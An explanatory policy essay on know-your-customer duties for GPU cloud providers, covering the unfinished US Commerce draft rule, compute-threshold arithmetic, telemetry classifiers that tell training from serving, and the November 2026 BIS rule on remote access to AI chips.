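Cloud vendors have contracts, invoices and usage records for the companies that rent their GPUs, but the government may never see them. In spring 2026 American cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers or tell the government about them, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop*. Researchers have argued for such a duty since 2023, and the US government once drafted one covering foreign customers.

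### A banking rule for GPU clouds

American banks must identify their customers and the real owners of corporate customers, and report suspicious activity. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed the same duty for companies that sell computing power. It would apply only above a threshold of total compute, and they suggested initially setting this near the level of leading models such as GPT-4. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into FLOP, so they would know when a customer was approaching the threshold and would have to check the customer before it got there.

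The provider would collect the company's registration documents and the names of its directors and beneficial owners. Under US rules, a beneficial owner is anyone who controls a company or owns at least 25% of it. For each owner, the provider would record a home address, date of birth, nationality and government ID number, and check these details against official registers. The customer would also have to explain what it wanted the GPUs for. The provider would watch for usage that didn't match this explanation, such as signs of training from a customer that had only asked to run finished models.

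Providers would report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Egan and Heim suggest that the profile could include an unclear source of funds, which is probably the criterion most likely to catch a covert developer.

Banking also shows how such a duty can fail. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Some customers responded by splitting their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice that is now a crime. Egan and Heim expect some GPU customers to divide their work similarly. They want providers to share information about such customers, although US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other.

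Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, expanded the idea into four roles for providers:

- **Securer:** protect the customer's model and data from thieves.
- **Record keeper:** store information on who used how much computing power, and give it to the government when the law requires.
- **Verifier:** check the customer's identity and whether the machines are doing what the customer declared.
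- **Enforcer:** restrict or cut off customers that break the rules.

Providers already do much of this for their own reasons. They guard their buildings, keep billing records and close the accounts of customers who break their terms. Enforcement could badly set back a covert developer, since its training run would stop and its checkpoints might be stuck on the provider's storage. The scheme depends mostly on verification, though, because the provider first has to notice that something is wrong.

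### The American rule that was never finished

The US proposal began as a response to the SolarWinds breach, discovered in 2020, in which hackers linked to Russia entered government networks, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. In January 2021, at the end of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) recounts that the plan stalled early in the Biden administration after the industry objected. The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan* describes growing opposition from executives at Amazon and other large companies when Biden's officials revived it.

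Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who train models using more than 10^26 FLOP. The Commerce Department published a draft rule covering both orders on 29 January 2024, which Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) summarises. Providers would have had to verify every foreign customer, however small, and the duty would also have applied to foreign resellers of their services.

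The reports on training were to include the expected compute, the start and end dates, and details of the model and of the customer's protection against hackers. A provider would have had to report a training run only if it knew about it. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* indicates that deliberately looking away would have counted as knowing. If the government saw a threat, it could have ordered the provider to close an account or refuse to open one.

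Officials took comments until 29 April 2024 and planned to finish the rule that year, but they didn't. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, which had been the basis for the reports on training. The identity checks had been called for in Trump's own 2021 order. In March 2025 AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed. The Commerce Department seems not to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the draft. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a separate export rule, in force since 19 November 2026, on remote access by companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

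Even if finalized, the rule would have missed many covert developers. It did not cover American customers, though Heim and colleagues recommended adding those that train frontier models. Its reporting threshold was 30 times the compute used to pretrain Beam and 77 times that used to pretrain Trinity Large. A small team renting a cluster of 2,048 GPUs would have stayed far below it.

### What GPU-hours can prove

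A provider can calculate the most compute a customer could possibly have used without looking at any of its data:

compute ≤ number of GPUs × rated speed × rental time

Suppose a customer rents 2,048 GPUs like Reflection's for 66 days, about what a model of Beam's size would need. Each GPU is rated at 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so over 66 days (5.7 million seconds) they could perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This rental alone therefore cannot have produced a 16-bit training run of 10^26 FLOP. It could have produced a run of 10^25 FLOP if the customer averaged at least 38% of the rated speed. Beam took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the maximum.

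The limit depends on the number format used for training. Customers can also train in 8-bit arithmetic, for which these chips are rated at about 5,000 trillion operations per second, and that raises the limit to 5.8 × 10^25 operations. A cautious provider would calculate the limit using the fastest format in which anyone can train.

Estimates of how many GPUs a training run needs are easy to get wrong. Heim and colleagues write that a run of 10^26 FLOP needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of their rated speed. That implies a rating of about 630 trillion operations per second, but the H100's usual 16-bit rating is about 990 trillion. At the higher rating, 38,000 GPUs are enough. A regulator that relied on the 60,000 figure would overlook smaller clusters capable of the same run.

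The same formula shows how much a customer would have to spend before it reached a given threshold. These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic and a price of $4 per GPU-hour:

| Threshold | GPU-hours at full rated speed | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 123,000 | $0.5 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 million | $4.9 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12.3 million | $49 million |

Only a few customers spend $49 million, so a provider could investigate each one thoroughly. A threshold low enough to include Trinity Large would be about half a million dollars, and plenty of ordinary businesses spend that much running finished models. The provider would need a way to distinguish those businesses from customers that train models.

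### Telling training from serving

Training and serving differ in their power use and network traffic. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs work near their rated power for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). When they pause together, the building's power use can fall within seconds to the 20–25% that idle machines need. In serving, the load varies with users' requests. Training GPUs also exchange data with each other in regular patterns but exchange little with the internet. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often already collect such measurements to improve their service.

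Early experiments showed that software could sort workloads by these signs. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished ten AI model designs with 95% accuracy, using measurements from a collection of more than 3,000 jobs at MIT. They warn that the results might not carry over to commercial clouds, and that a 5% error rate could be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. The experiment also did not include anyone trying to hide their workload.

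Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested the harder case. They made 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were serving, and the rest were other work such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they read nine values that every recent NVIDIA GPU reports, including its power draw, temperature and memory use. They then used a random forest, a program that combines the votes of 400 decision trees, to predict whether the GPU was training.

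The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It identified 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else. Rahman and Tajdari point out that training takes about three times as much computation per token as serving. A customer can spread that computation out or reduce it, but can't train without it.

They also disguised 421 of the training runs, in 20 different ways over five rounds, and improved the classifier after each round. They always tested it on a disguise it hadn't seen. On servers with several GPUs, it still detected at least 99.6% of the training. Its worst results, between 43% and 87%, came when the person hiding the training had been able to study an earlier version of the classifier.

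Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured electricity from outside the GPU, using a probe clamped around the power cables of one H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models, each in both training and serving, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier reached 97% accuracy on models it hadn't been trained on. Another 680 samples contained disguised training. Of the four disguises the classifier hadn't been trained on, it detected three at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that checked for a short dip in power during each update to the model's weights raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%.

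The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%. At a 69% reduction, a 66-day run would take about seven months and cost more than three times as much in rent. The longer run would also give the vendor's staff more time to become curious about it.

These results are good, but a provider would still face many false alarms. Suppose it monitors 1,000 large customers, of whom 20 train secretly and 980 only serve models. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier would flag all 20 and also 30 innocent customers, so three-fifths of its alarms would be wrong. Those rates are for 30 seconds of data. With weeks of data from thousands of GPUs, chance errors would mostly cancel out, but an unusual serving job that always looks like training would keep raising alarms. Somebody would have to talk to these customers before reporting them.

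The largest test also used only eight GPUs in one server. Bigger runs are probably easier to recognise because they involve more communication, but neither experiment shows this. Reinforcement learning may be harder to recognise. In Beam's reinforcement learning run, about four-fifths of the GPUs were serving the model at any moment, so a classifier that judged each GPU separately would correctly label most of the run as serving. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the difference between training and serving may become too small to base regulation on.

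### What each kind of vendor can see

How much of this a vendor can use depends on what it sells. The table shows what it normally has without asking the customer for anything more:

| Information | Bare-metal rental | Managed cluster | Training API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Yes | Yes | Yes, but perhaps only a card and an account |
| Amount of computing | GPU-hours | GPU-hours | Tokens processed for each model |
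| Power and network traffic | Measured outside the servers | Yes | Yes |
| Readings from inside the GPU | Only with the customer's help | Yes | Yes |
| List of jobs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training text and model weights | No | Stored there, but normally off limits | Yes |

Rahman and Tajdari assume that the customer doesn't control the machine's operating system, which fits a managed cluster. On bare metal, the customer installs the operating system and could switch off the readings or send false ones. The vendor would then have to rely on its power meters and network switches. Since it owns the building, it could also attach probes like Gargiulo and Kulp's, though putting one on every GPU in a large cluster would be a big installation.

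Cloud providers get similar information about a customer's total compute from managed clusters and bare metal, and this may be all a regulator needs for a first look. Normally, only the vendor of a training API, such as Tinker, handles the training text.

Encrypted computing could hide some of this information from the provider. Recent GPUs and processors have a protected mode, called a trusted execution environment, that hides code and data even from the machine's owner. A training API built this way could process a customer's text without letting the vendor's staff read it. The vendor would still know how many GPUs were busy, for how long and with how much power, so its estimate of the most compute the customer could have used would not change.

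The same protection could help an honest customer. Heim and colleagues describe how the chip could confirm a single fact, such as that the customer did not use a certain dataset, while keeping the rest secret. As of 2024, companies had not shown that this worked in everyday operation. A covert developer would also be unlikely to volunteer for it, so a government would have to make such proof a condition of renting a large cluster.

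### Shenzhen University's cloud account

Reuters journalists, rather than a cloud provider, revealed the best-known case of access to restricted chips through the cloud. US export rules barred NVIDIA from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China. In 2024 the journalists found in public procurement papers that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon account that gave it access to both. The papers named an intermediary, Yunda Technology, but did not specify the project, according to the Reuters text in Lincoln Daily News' *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals*.

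At least 11 Chinese organisations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services, many of them through intermediaries. US rules banned selling the restricted chips to China but not renting them out through the cloud (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Amazon said it complied with all applicable US laws (Taipei Times, 2024). That was probably true, and it had no duty to report these customers. In 2025 the Commerce Department dropped a broader Biden-era export rule. According to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, this apparently left no US export control on renting out computing power.

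Supporters of KYC often cite this case, but a scheme with a high compute threshold would have missed it. At $4 per GPU-hour, $28,000 pays for 7,000 GPU-hours, or eight GPUs for about five weeks. On H100s, that is at most 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, 1/4,000 of the threshold in Biden's order. The identity checks in the Commerce Department's draft might have caught it, because they applied to all foreign customers and to resellers. Companies objected to these checks as too broad.

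The university was also an unusually easy customer to find. Public bodies in China put such contracts out to tender, so it published its purchases. A covert developer would not publish its purchases, and the authorities would depend on records that only the vendor and any intermediary hold.

### Fewer insiders, more outsiders

A covert developer that rents computing infrastructure needs fewer insiders, but the vendor's staff and records could also expose the project. Renting helps the developer stay hidden only if they are less likely to do so than the insiders they replace.

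Suppose each insider has a chance p of exposing the project before it ends, independently of the others, and renting saves k insiders. Let q be the extra chance of discovery through the vendor. Renting makes the project safer for the developer only if:

q < 1 − (1 − p)^k

A top vendor might have reduced the number of people Imbue needed by up to about three, and Arcee used seven people from Prime Intellect. The next table shows the value of q at which renting stops being an advantage. The probabilities per insider are only illustrative.

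| Chance that one insider exposes the project | Three insiders saved | Seven insiders saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% |
| 2% | 6% | 13% |
| 5% | 14% | 30% |

Without a duty to investigate its customers, a vendor could easily do little to identify or report them. Its sales staff mainly want to know whether the buyer can pay, and reporting a customer with 2,048 GPUs would end a contract worth about $72 million a year. In the Shenzhen case, neither the intermediary nor Amazon seems to have alerted anyone.

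An enforced duty would change this a great deal. A new company with no products, unclear funding and 2,048 GPUs on one network is the sort of customer that Egan and Heim's checks would stop. The checks seem very unlikely to fail nine times out of ten, at least if providers faced serious penalties for carelessness. In that case, renting would usually be riskier for the developer than hiring a few more engineers.

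The formula leaves out some important factors. Insiders can go to prison along with their employer, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. The vendor's engineers don't have that reason, but they also know much less. Owning the machines also involves outsiders, so q should count only the additional risk from renting. The vendor's records also last, so an investigator who learns of the project from an insider can use them to prove how large the run was and who paid for it, though by then the training may have finished and the model may already exist.

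### Objections to the duty

Cloud customers worry about privacy. A visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, replies in Issues in Science and Technology that under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, providers would collect facts about customers but leave their private content alone, as banks do. This is a good answer for identity checks, but monitoring how customers use their machines is more intrusive, because power and job records can show when a company is preparing a new model. Heim and colleagues would limit the monitoring to the few companies that could train a frontier model. The Commerce Department's draft was harder to defend because it required personal details from every foreign customer.

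Cost is another concern. US financial companies spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, and Egan and Heim acknowledge that critics find the financial-crime rules burdensome. Their own scheme would be far cheaper because it covers a handful of customers at a few large providers. That argument is weaker if the threshold is lowered to the half-million-dollar level that would include Trinity Large. Allison and Triolo add that providers don't normally know how a customer tests its models or whether hackers have broken in. Providers would have to rely on the customer's own account, which a covert developer would falsify.

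A strict rule in one country may send customers to another. Egan and Heim answer that most large cloud companies are American and that the US strongly influences the supply of chips, so other countries might follow its standards. Some don't want to, and a group of French experts warned President Macron that the American plan threatened trade secrets and could strengthen US dominance. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers should report to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other. This would be easier for allies to accept, but a covert developer could still look for a provider in a country that had not joined.

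A covert developer might also buy its own GPUs and have no cloud provider to report it. Both proposals try to include companies that use their own data centres, so that a large technology company can't avoid reporting by calling its training internal. That works for companies the government knows about, but a secret owner would not report itself, and a government has to track the GPUs to find it.

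### Registering the clusters

Biden's order took a first step in this direction by requiring owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second. Reaching it would take about 44,000 of Reflection's GPUs at their 16-bit rating, more than 20 times the 2,048 GPUs that Arcee used.

In 2025 Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development, proposed an international agreement to register clusters and monitor how their owners use them. As Rahman and Tajdari summarise it, governments would monitor, restrict or ban training above certain amounts of compute, but still allow people to run existing models. Rahman also works at MIRI, and the pair's classifier is meant to help enforce such agreements.

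Registration would cover both rented and privately owned clusters, so a covert developer could not avoid it by leaving the cloud. But private clusters would be harder to verify. A cloud provider can check its customer with equipment the customer doesn't control, whereas the owner of a cluster controls everything in the building and could feed an inspector false readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their method needs GPUs that protect the readings from tampering, sign them so that nobody can substitute others, and run only approved monitoring software.

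Inspectors could instead bring their own instruments, such as Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, but they would need access to the building and probably a permanent presence there. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explores a method that needs only a meter outside the chips. It searches a data centre's total power use for the steady rhythm of training steps among many smaller jobs. So far it has been tried only on simulated data, because real measurements were not available.

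None of these methods finds an unregistered cluster. To find one, governments would have to track chips from the factory and account for any that go missing. A vendor that rents out thousands of GPUs is much easier to find because it advertises them.

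## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips

A Commerce Department rule that took effect in November 2026 makes many GPU vendors find out who owns their customers. US export controls already stopped Chinese companies from buying NVIDIA's best chips, but the companies could still legally rent them in a third country, and many did so in Southeast Asia. Renting them this way now requires a US licence above a certain amount of computing power. The department never finished a separate rule on identifying foreign cloud customers.

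### What needs a licence

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued it as an interim final rule, which applies while the public is still commenting on it.

An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through an office in Singapore.

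US export law treats a company as knowing a fact if the company is aware that the fact is very likely true, or if it deliberately avoids finding out. BIS also requires chip exporters and data centres to check their customers, including whether people in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. Indirect access also counts, so a neocloud that sells to a reseller has to ask who the reseller's customers are.

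Morrison Foerster describes three provisions that make the rule harder to avoid:

- Data centres count as one if their networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as a single unit. Dividing a cluster between two connected buildings doesn't help.
- A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese ones above the threshold, even if it has changed owners since.
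- American chips count even inside a foreign-made server. Export rules often ignore foreign products with only a small share of American parts.

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. BIS considers them less of a security threat. To use this exemption, a vendor has to know what its customer runs, which it can't learn by checking who owns the customer. A classifier that only separates training from serving wouldn't be enough either, because recommender systems also need training. Many vendors will probably have to rely on the customer's word.

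Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way on 19 November can arrive without a new licence until 21 December. The public can comment until 19 January. BIS will decide licence applications case by case.

BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because it sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass chips on. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in the restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad, so that they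 can't easily replace the chips they may no longer rent. BIS formally withdrew the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which the government had never enforced.

### How much computing the threshold allows

TPP measures a chip's power in a way that allows for different number formats:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. In 8-bit arithmetic it is twice as fast, but the numbers are half as long, so the result is the same. The threshold therefore works out at:

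12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 40% MFU, close to what Meta reached with Llama 3, these GPUs could do the following amount of training in 90 days:

760 × 990 trillion × 40% × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is almost twice the compute used to train Trinity Large. But if the chips ran at 10% of their rated speed, as Arcee's did, a cluster of this size would need nearly seven months for the same run.

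Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers:

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 | 990 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B300 | 2,250 | at least 36,000 | at most 333 |

The B300 figures are limits because export rules use the number format that gives the highest TPP, and the B300 is especially fast in 4-bit arithmetic. Even at the 16-bit rating, five of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks would exceed the threshold. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre. Biden's order on AI set a threshold for reporting clusters that was 133 times as high.

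The threshold limits how much computing a company can rent at one time, but not the total over a training run. A Chinese company that stayed just below it for a year could do about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% MFU with 16-bit arithmetic, almost three times as much as Beam's pretraining. With 8-bit arithmetic it could do up to twice that. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in Biden's order, would take more than ten years at 16 bits. The rule therefore hinders Chinese companies much more in training frontier models than in training medium-sized ones.

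They could also rent from several unconnected data centres, which would help more with reinforcement learning than with pretraining. It is unclear how far this could go before the sites counted as linked. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment to BIS on both the threshold and the way it adds up computing power.

The rule does not cover small customers. For example, Shenzhen University's Amazon account would have paid for about eight H100s, or 1% of the threshold.

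### Whether renting can count as an export

BIS had said in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. BIS regulates the movement of goods, software and technology, and a customer who only sends data to a foreign server and gets results back never receives the chip.

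The new rule mostly leaves that position in place and regulates the chip instead. BIS can restrict an export because of what the buyer plans to do with the goods, and it now treats serving Chinese companies on a large scale as a reason to do so. Export law also counts a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer, so a Malaysian data centre that takes on a large Chinese tenant "transfers" its chips even if they stay where they are. Wiley Rein's lawyers conclude that BIS has narrowed its old exception considerably but has not abolished it.

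This reasoning is weakest for data centres that were already serving Chinese customers. Their operators bought the chips when BIS publicly treated renting as outside its rules, and have used them the same way since. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". BIS threatens future restrictions on operators that don't get a licence, and it can probably impose them even if a court rejects those claims, because it can refuse the operators new chips.

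Congress could settle the question by law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote access to restricted technology. The Senate had not passed it by early December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it as pending legislation. If the act became law, BIS would no longer need to describe a rental as a transfer of chips.

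The act could also close a gap in the rule. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Export controls on chips don't apply there because the chips never leave the country. A law on remote access could cover them because it would apply to connecting to the chips rather than shipping them.

### The Malaysian data centres and Megaspeed

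Before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the Commerce Department hoped to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips through data centres in other countries. The Wall Street Journal then reported that giant data centres in Malaysia had become an important source of NVIDIA computing power for China's leading AI companies. The rule came out on 16 November, a few days after Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive.

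Huang stepped down after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, who had earlier been an executive at Megaspeed. US officials suspect that this company, based in Singapore, helped NVIDIA chips reach China. When reports of a US investigation appeared in 2025, Megaspeed denied breaking the law and said it complied with US export controls. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have hastened the rule, but it can't be the only reason. Huang returned as chief executive about a week after the rule was released.

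Before November, smuggling chips into China was illegal, but renting them to a Chinese company in Malaysia was not. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a post in the newsletter AI: Reset to Zero, argues that most of what the Wall Street Journal described was a system the US government had chosen for good reasons. This is a fair defence of the companies that rented out chips openly, but it does not show that the system was wise, since a rented chip trains a model just as well as a smuggled one.

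The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the president's security advisers on the National Security Council ordered and wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan they had never seen another BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS still has to decide the licence applications and investigate violations.

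### What NVIDIA and its sellers now ask

NVIDIA had started to limit its customers' Chinese business before the rule. In early November the Financial Times reported that the company wanted cloud providers to do at least 51% of their business with companies with no ties to China. ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026), a Russian summary, adds that NVIDIA didn't publish the limit and that its sales staff and regional offices told customers in person. The limit applied worldwide. NVIDIA has also said it won't sell to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms.

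Some sellers of NVIDIA chips went further than the rule requires after it took effect. On 26 November, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter who said sellers had told neoclouds they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays the report and notes that NVIDIA did not immediately respond to it. The rule still lets a data centre rent smaller amounts to Chinese customers without a licence. But a seller can lose its business over a violation, and refusing every neocloud with a Chinese tenant is simpler than working out each tenant's TPP.

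A third condition matters more for covert developers because it applies to customers from every country. Before it allocates any chips, NVIDIA now asks neoclouds for a list of their customers and each one's capacity needs. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, attributes this to The Information, probably to its newsletter *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, which describes how closely Huang has always watched chip distribution. NVIDIA can also take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. NVIDIA declined to comment on the report and has not published the conditions.

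Faisal attributes the lists to export controls, but NVIDIA also has commercial reasons for them. The Information's newsletter mentions growing worries about a glut of AI chips next year. Knowing who will use the chips helps NVIDIA distinguish real demand from orders by neoclouds that hope to find tenants later, and identify companies that might buy from it directly. The lists would probably be useful to NVIDIA even without the rule.

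### Cancelled orders and falling rents

NVIDIA also told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz and the Financial Times. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) describes the halt as temporary. According to Nanos and colleagues, Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in the region that they can't ship servers already on order, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold.

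The halt probably also affects projects with no Chinese customers, because these countries now need licences for almost all advanced chips. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes a booming data-centre industry in the region, and Garcia Herrero expects the industry's financiers to lose money along with the Chinese AI companies.

Estimates of the total cost measure different things, so they can't be added up:

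| Estimate | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule | $12.58 billion | SemiAnalysis |
| Possible loss of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue next year | $44–62 billion | Jefferies, an investment bank |

The first figure comes from the same article by Nanos and colleagues in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the current B300 rent of $7.19 an hour, that amount would pay for 200,000 GPUs for a year, or 67,000 for three years. It includes delayed business, some of which may come back once a vendor gets a licence or finds another tenant. Faisal reports Jefferies' estimate, a forecast that depends on how many licences BIS grants and where else NVIDIA can sell the chips.

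Share prices are a poor guide to the rule's effect. Nebius shares fell 26.7% and CoreWeave shares fell 19.9% between 13 November and the end of the month, but NVIDIA's chief executive left and returned around the same time, and investors were already worried about a glut.

Thousands of B300s have come up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centres with Chinese tenants. The average rent for a B300 fell by about 7% in a month. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Liquid Compute, who says Asian data centres with spare capacity are "trying to broker it into the US".

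This makes it easier for a covert developer from a country the rule doesn't cover to rent GPUs. In September neoclouds could still choose their customers, but a data centre operator that has just lost its main tenant still has to repay its loans and will be less inclined to ask a new customer why it needs 2,000 GPUs. Buying the surplus chips would be harder, at least in the five countries, where a sale between two local companies now also needs a licence.

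### Supporters, critics and the problem of enforcement

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, calls the rule "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He expects it to protect America's lead in AI. The basic argument for the rule is hard to dispute, since a ban on selling chips achieves little if a company barred from buying them can use as many as it likes over the internet.

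The Chinese government has threatened countermeasures. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese companies could move training to data centres in China and use foreign ones to run finished models, according to AIAIAI.FYI. BIS counts both uses towards the threshold, so the companies would still need a licence or have to keep their foreign use below the threshold. They would also be limited to training on the chips they can get in China.

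They seem to have many such chips already. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted NVIDIA chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have ended up in China. An eight-GPU H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts could power more than a million H100s, or about 1,500 times the new threshold.

Part of the evidence comes from public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where a server goes first, while China records where it was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, so the gap alone doesn't prove anything illegal. But servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and hardly any ordinary server costs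 that much. These prices make large-scale smuggling very plausible, although the 1.5-gigawatt figure also depends on SemiAnalysis's private sources.

BIS may have had trouble tracking even physical hardware that passes through customs, and a rental contract is much easier to hide. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about the rule's costs, its choice of countries and the bureau's capacity to enforce it. To catch a violation, investigators would have to learn which companies use a foreign data centre, who ultimately owns them and how much computing power they get. Much of that information is in contracts and billing records in countries where BIS can't simply demand them.

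BIS can make up for this in two ways. It can refuse new chips to a data centre that breaks the rule, which would put a neocloud out of business if it depends on offering the latest generation. It can also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions or stricter licensing. Neither would deter a small company that bought its chips through an intermediary and plans to close after using them for three years.

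Front companies are the other weakness. A Chinese developer could rent through a company in a third country whose registered owner has no visible link to China. Vendors have to look for indirect control, but company registers in many countries either omit the real owners or list whoever the company names. Neoclouds also have less experience than banks with such investigations, and even banks miss many cases.

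### Why a covert developer could fall outside the rule

The rule affected vendors within two weeks, before BIS had announced any penalties. NVIDIA stopped shipments to four countries, its sellers started asking neoclouds about their tenants, and banks froze loans. The rule had this effect because almost every neocloud depends on NVIDIA, which can't risk losing its export licences. A regulator that wants to influence hundreds of GPU vendors can therefore start with their supplier.

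It helps much less against a covert developer, because the licence depends on where the customer has its headquarters. How much this matters varies with the type of customer:

| Covert developer | Does the licence requirement for remote access apply? |
|---|---|
| Chinese company renting more than 12 million TPP abroad | Yes |
| Chinese company renting less | No |
| Chinese company using a data centre in the US | Apparently not |
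| European or Gulf company, renting anywhere | No |
| American company, renting anywhere | No |
| Criminal group with a front company outside the listed countries | Only if the vendor discovers control from a listed country |

A German company could rent 2,048 B300s in Malaysia, more than six times the threshold, and train a secret model without breaking this rule. The data centre might need a licence to import the chips, but not because of what the German company does with them. The company could also rent chips in Texas without an export licence.

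The customer checks do have a useful side effect. To identify companies with Chinese owners, a vendor has to find out who owns all its large customers. An honest vendor outside the US will therefore ask the German company about its ownership too, and will probably keep the answers in case BIS asks for proof. The result is part of the know-your-customer duty that researchers have proposed, applied to customers the rule doesn't target. Two important parts are missing, because the vendor doesn't have to ask what the customer is training or report it to anyone.

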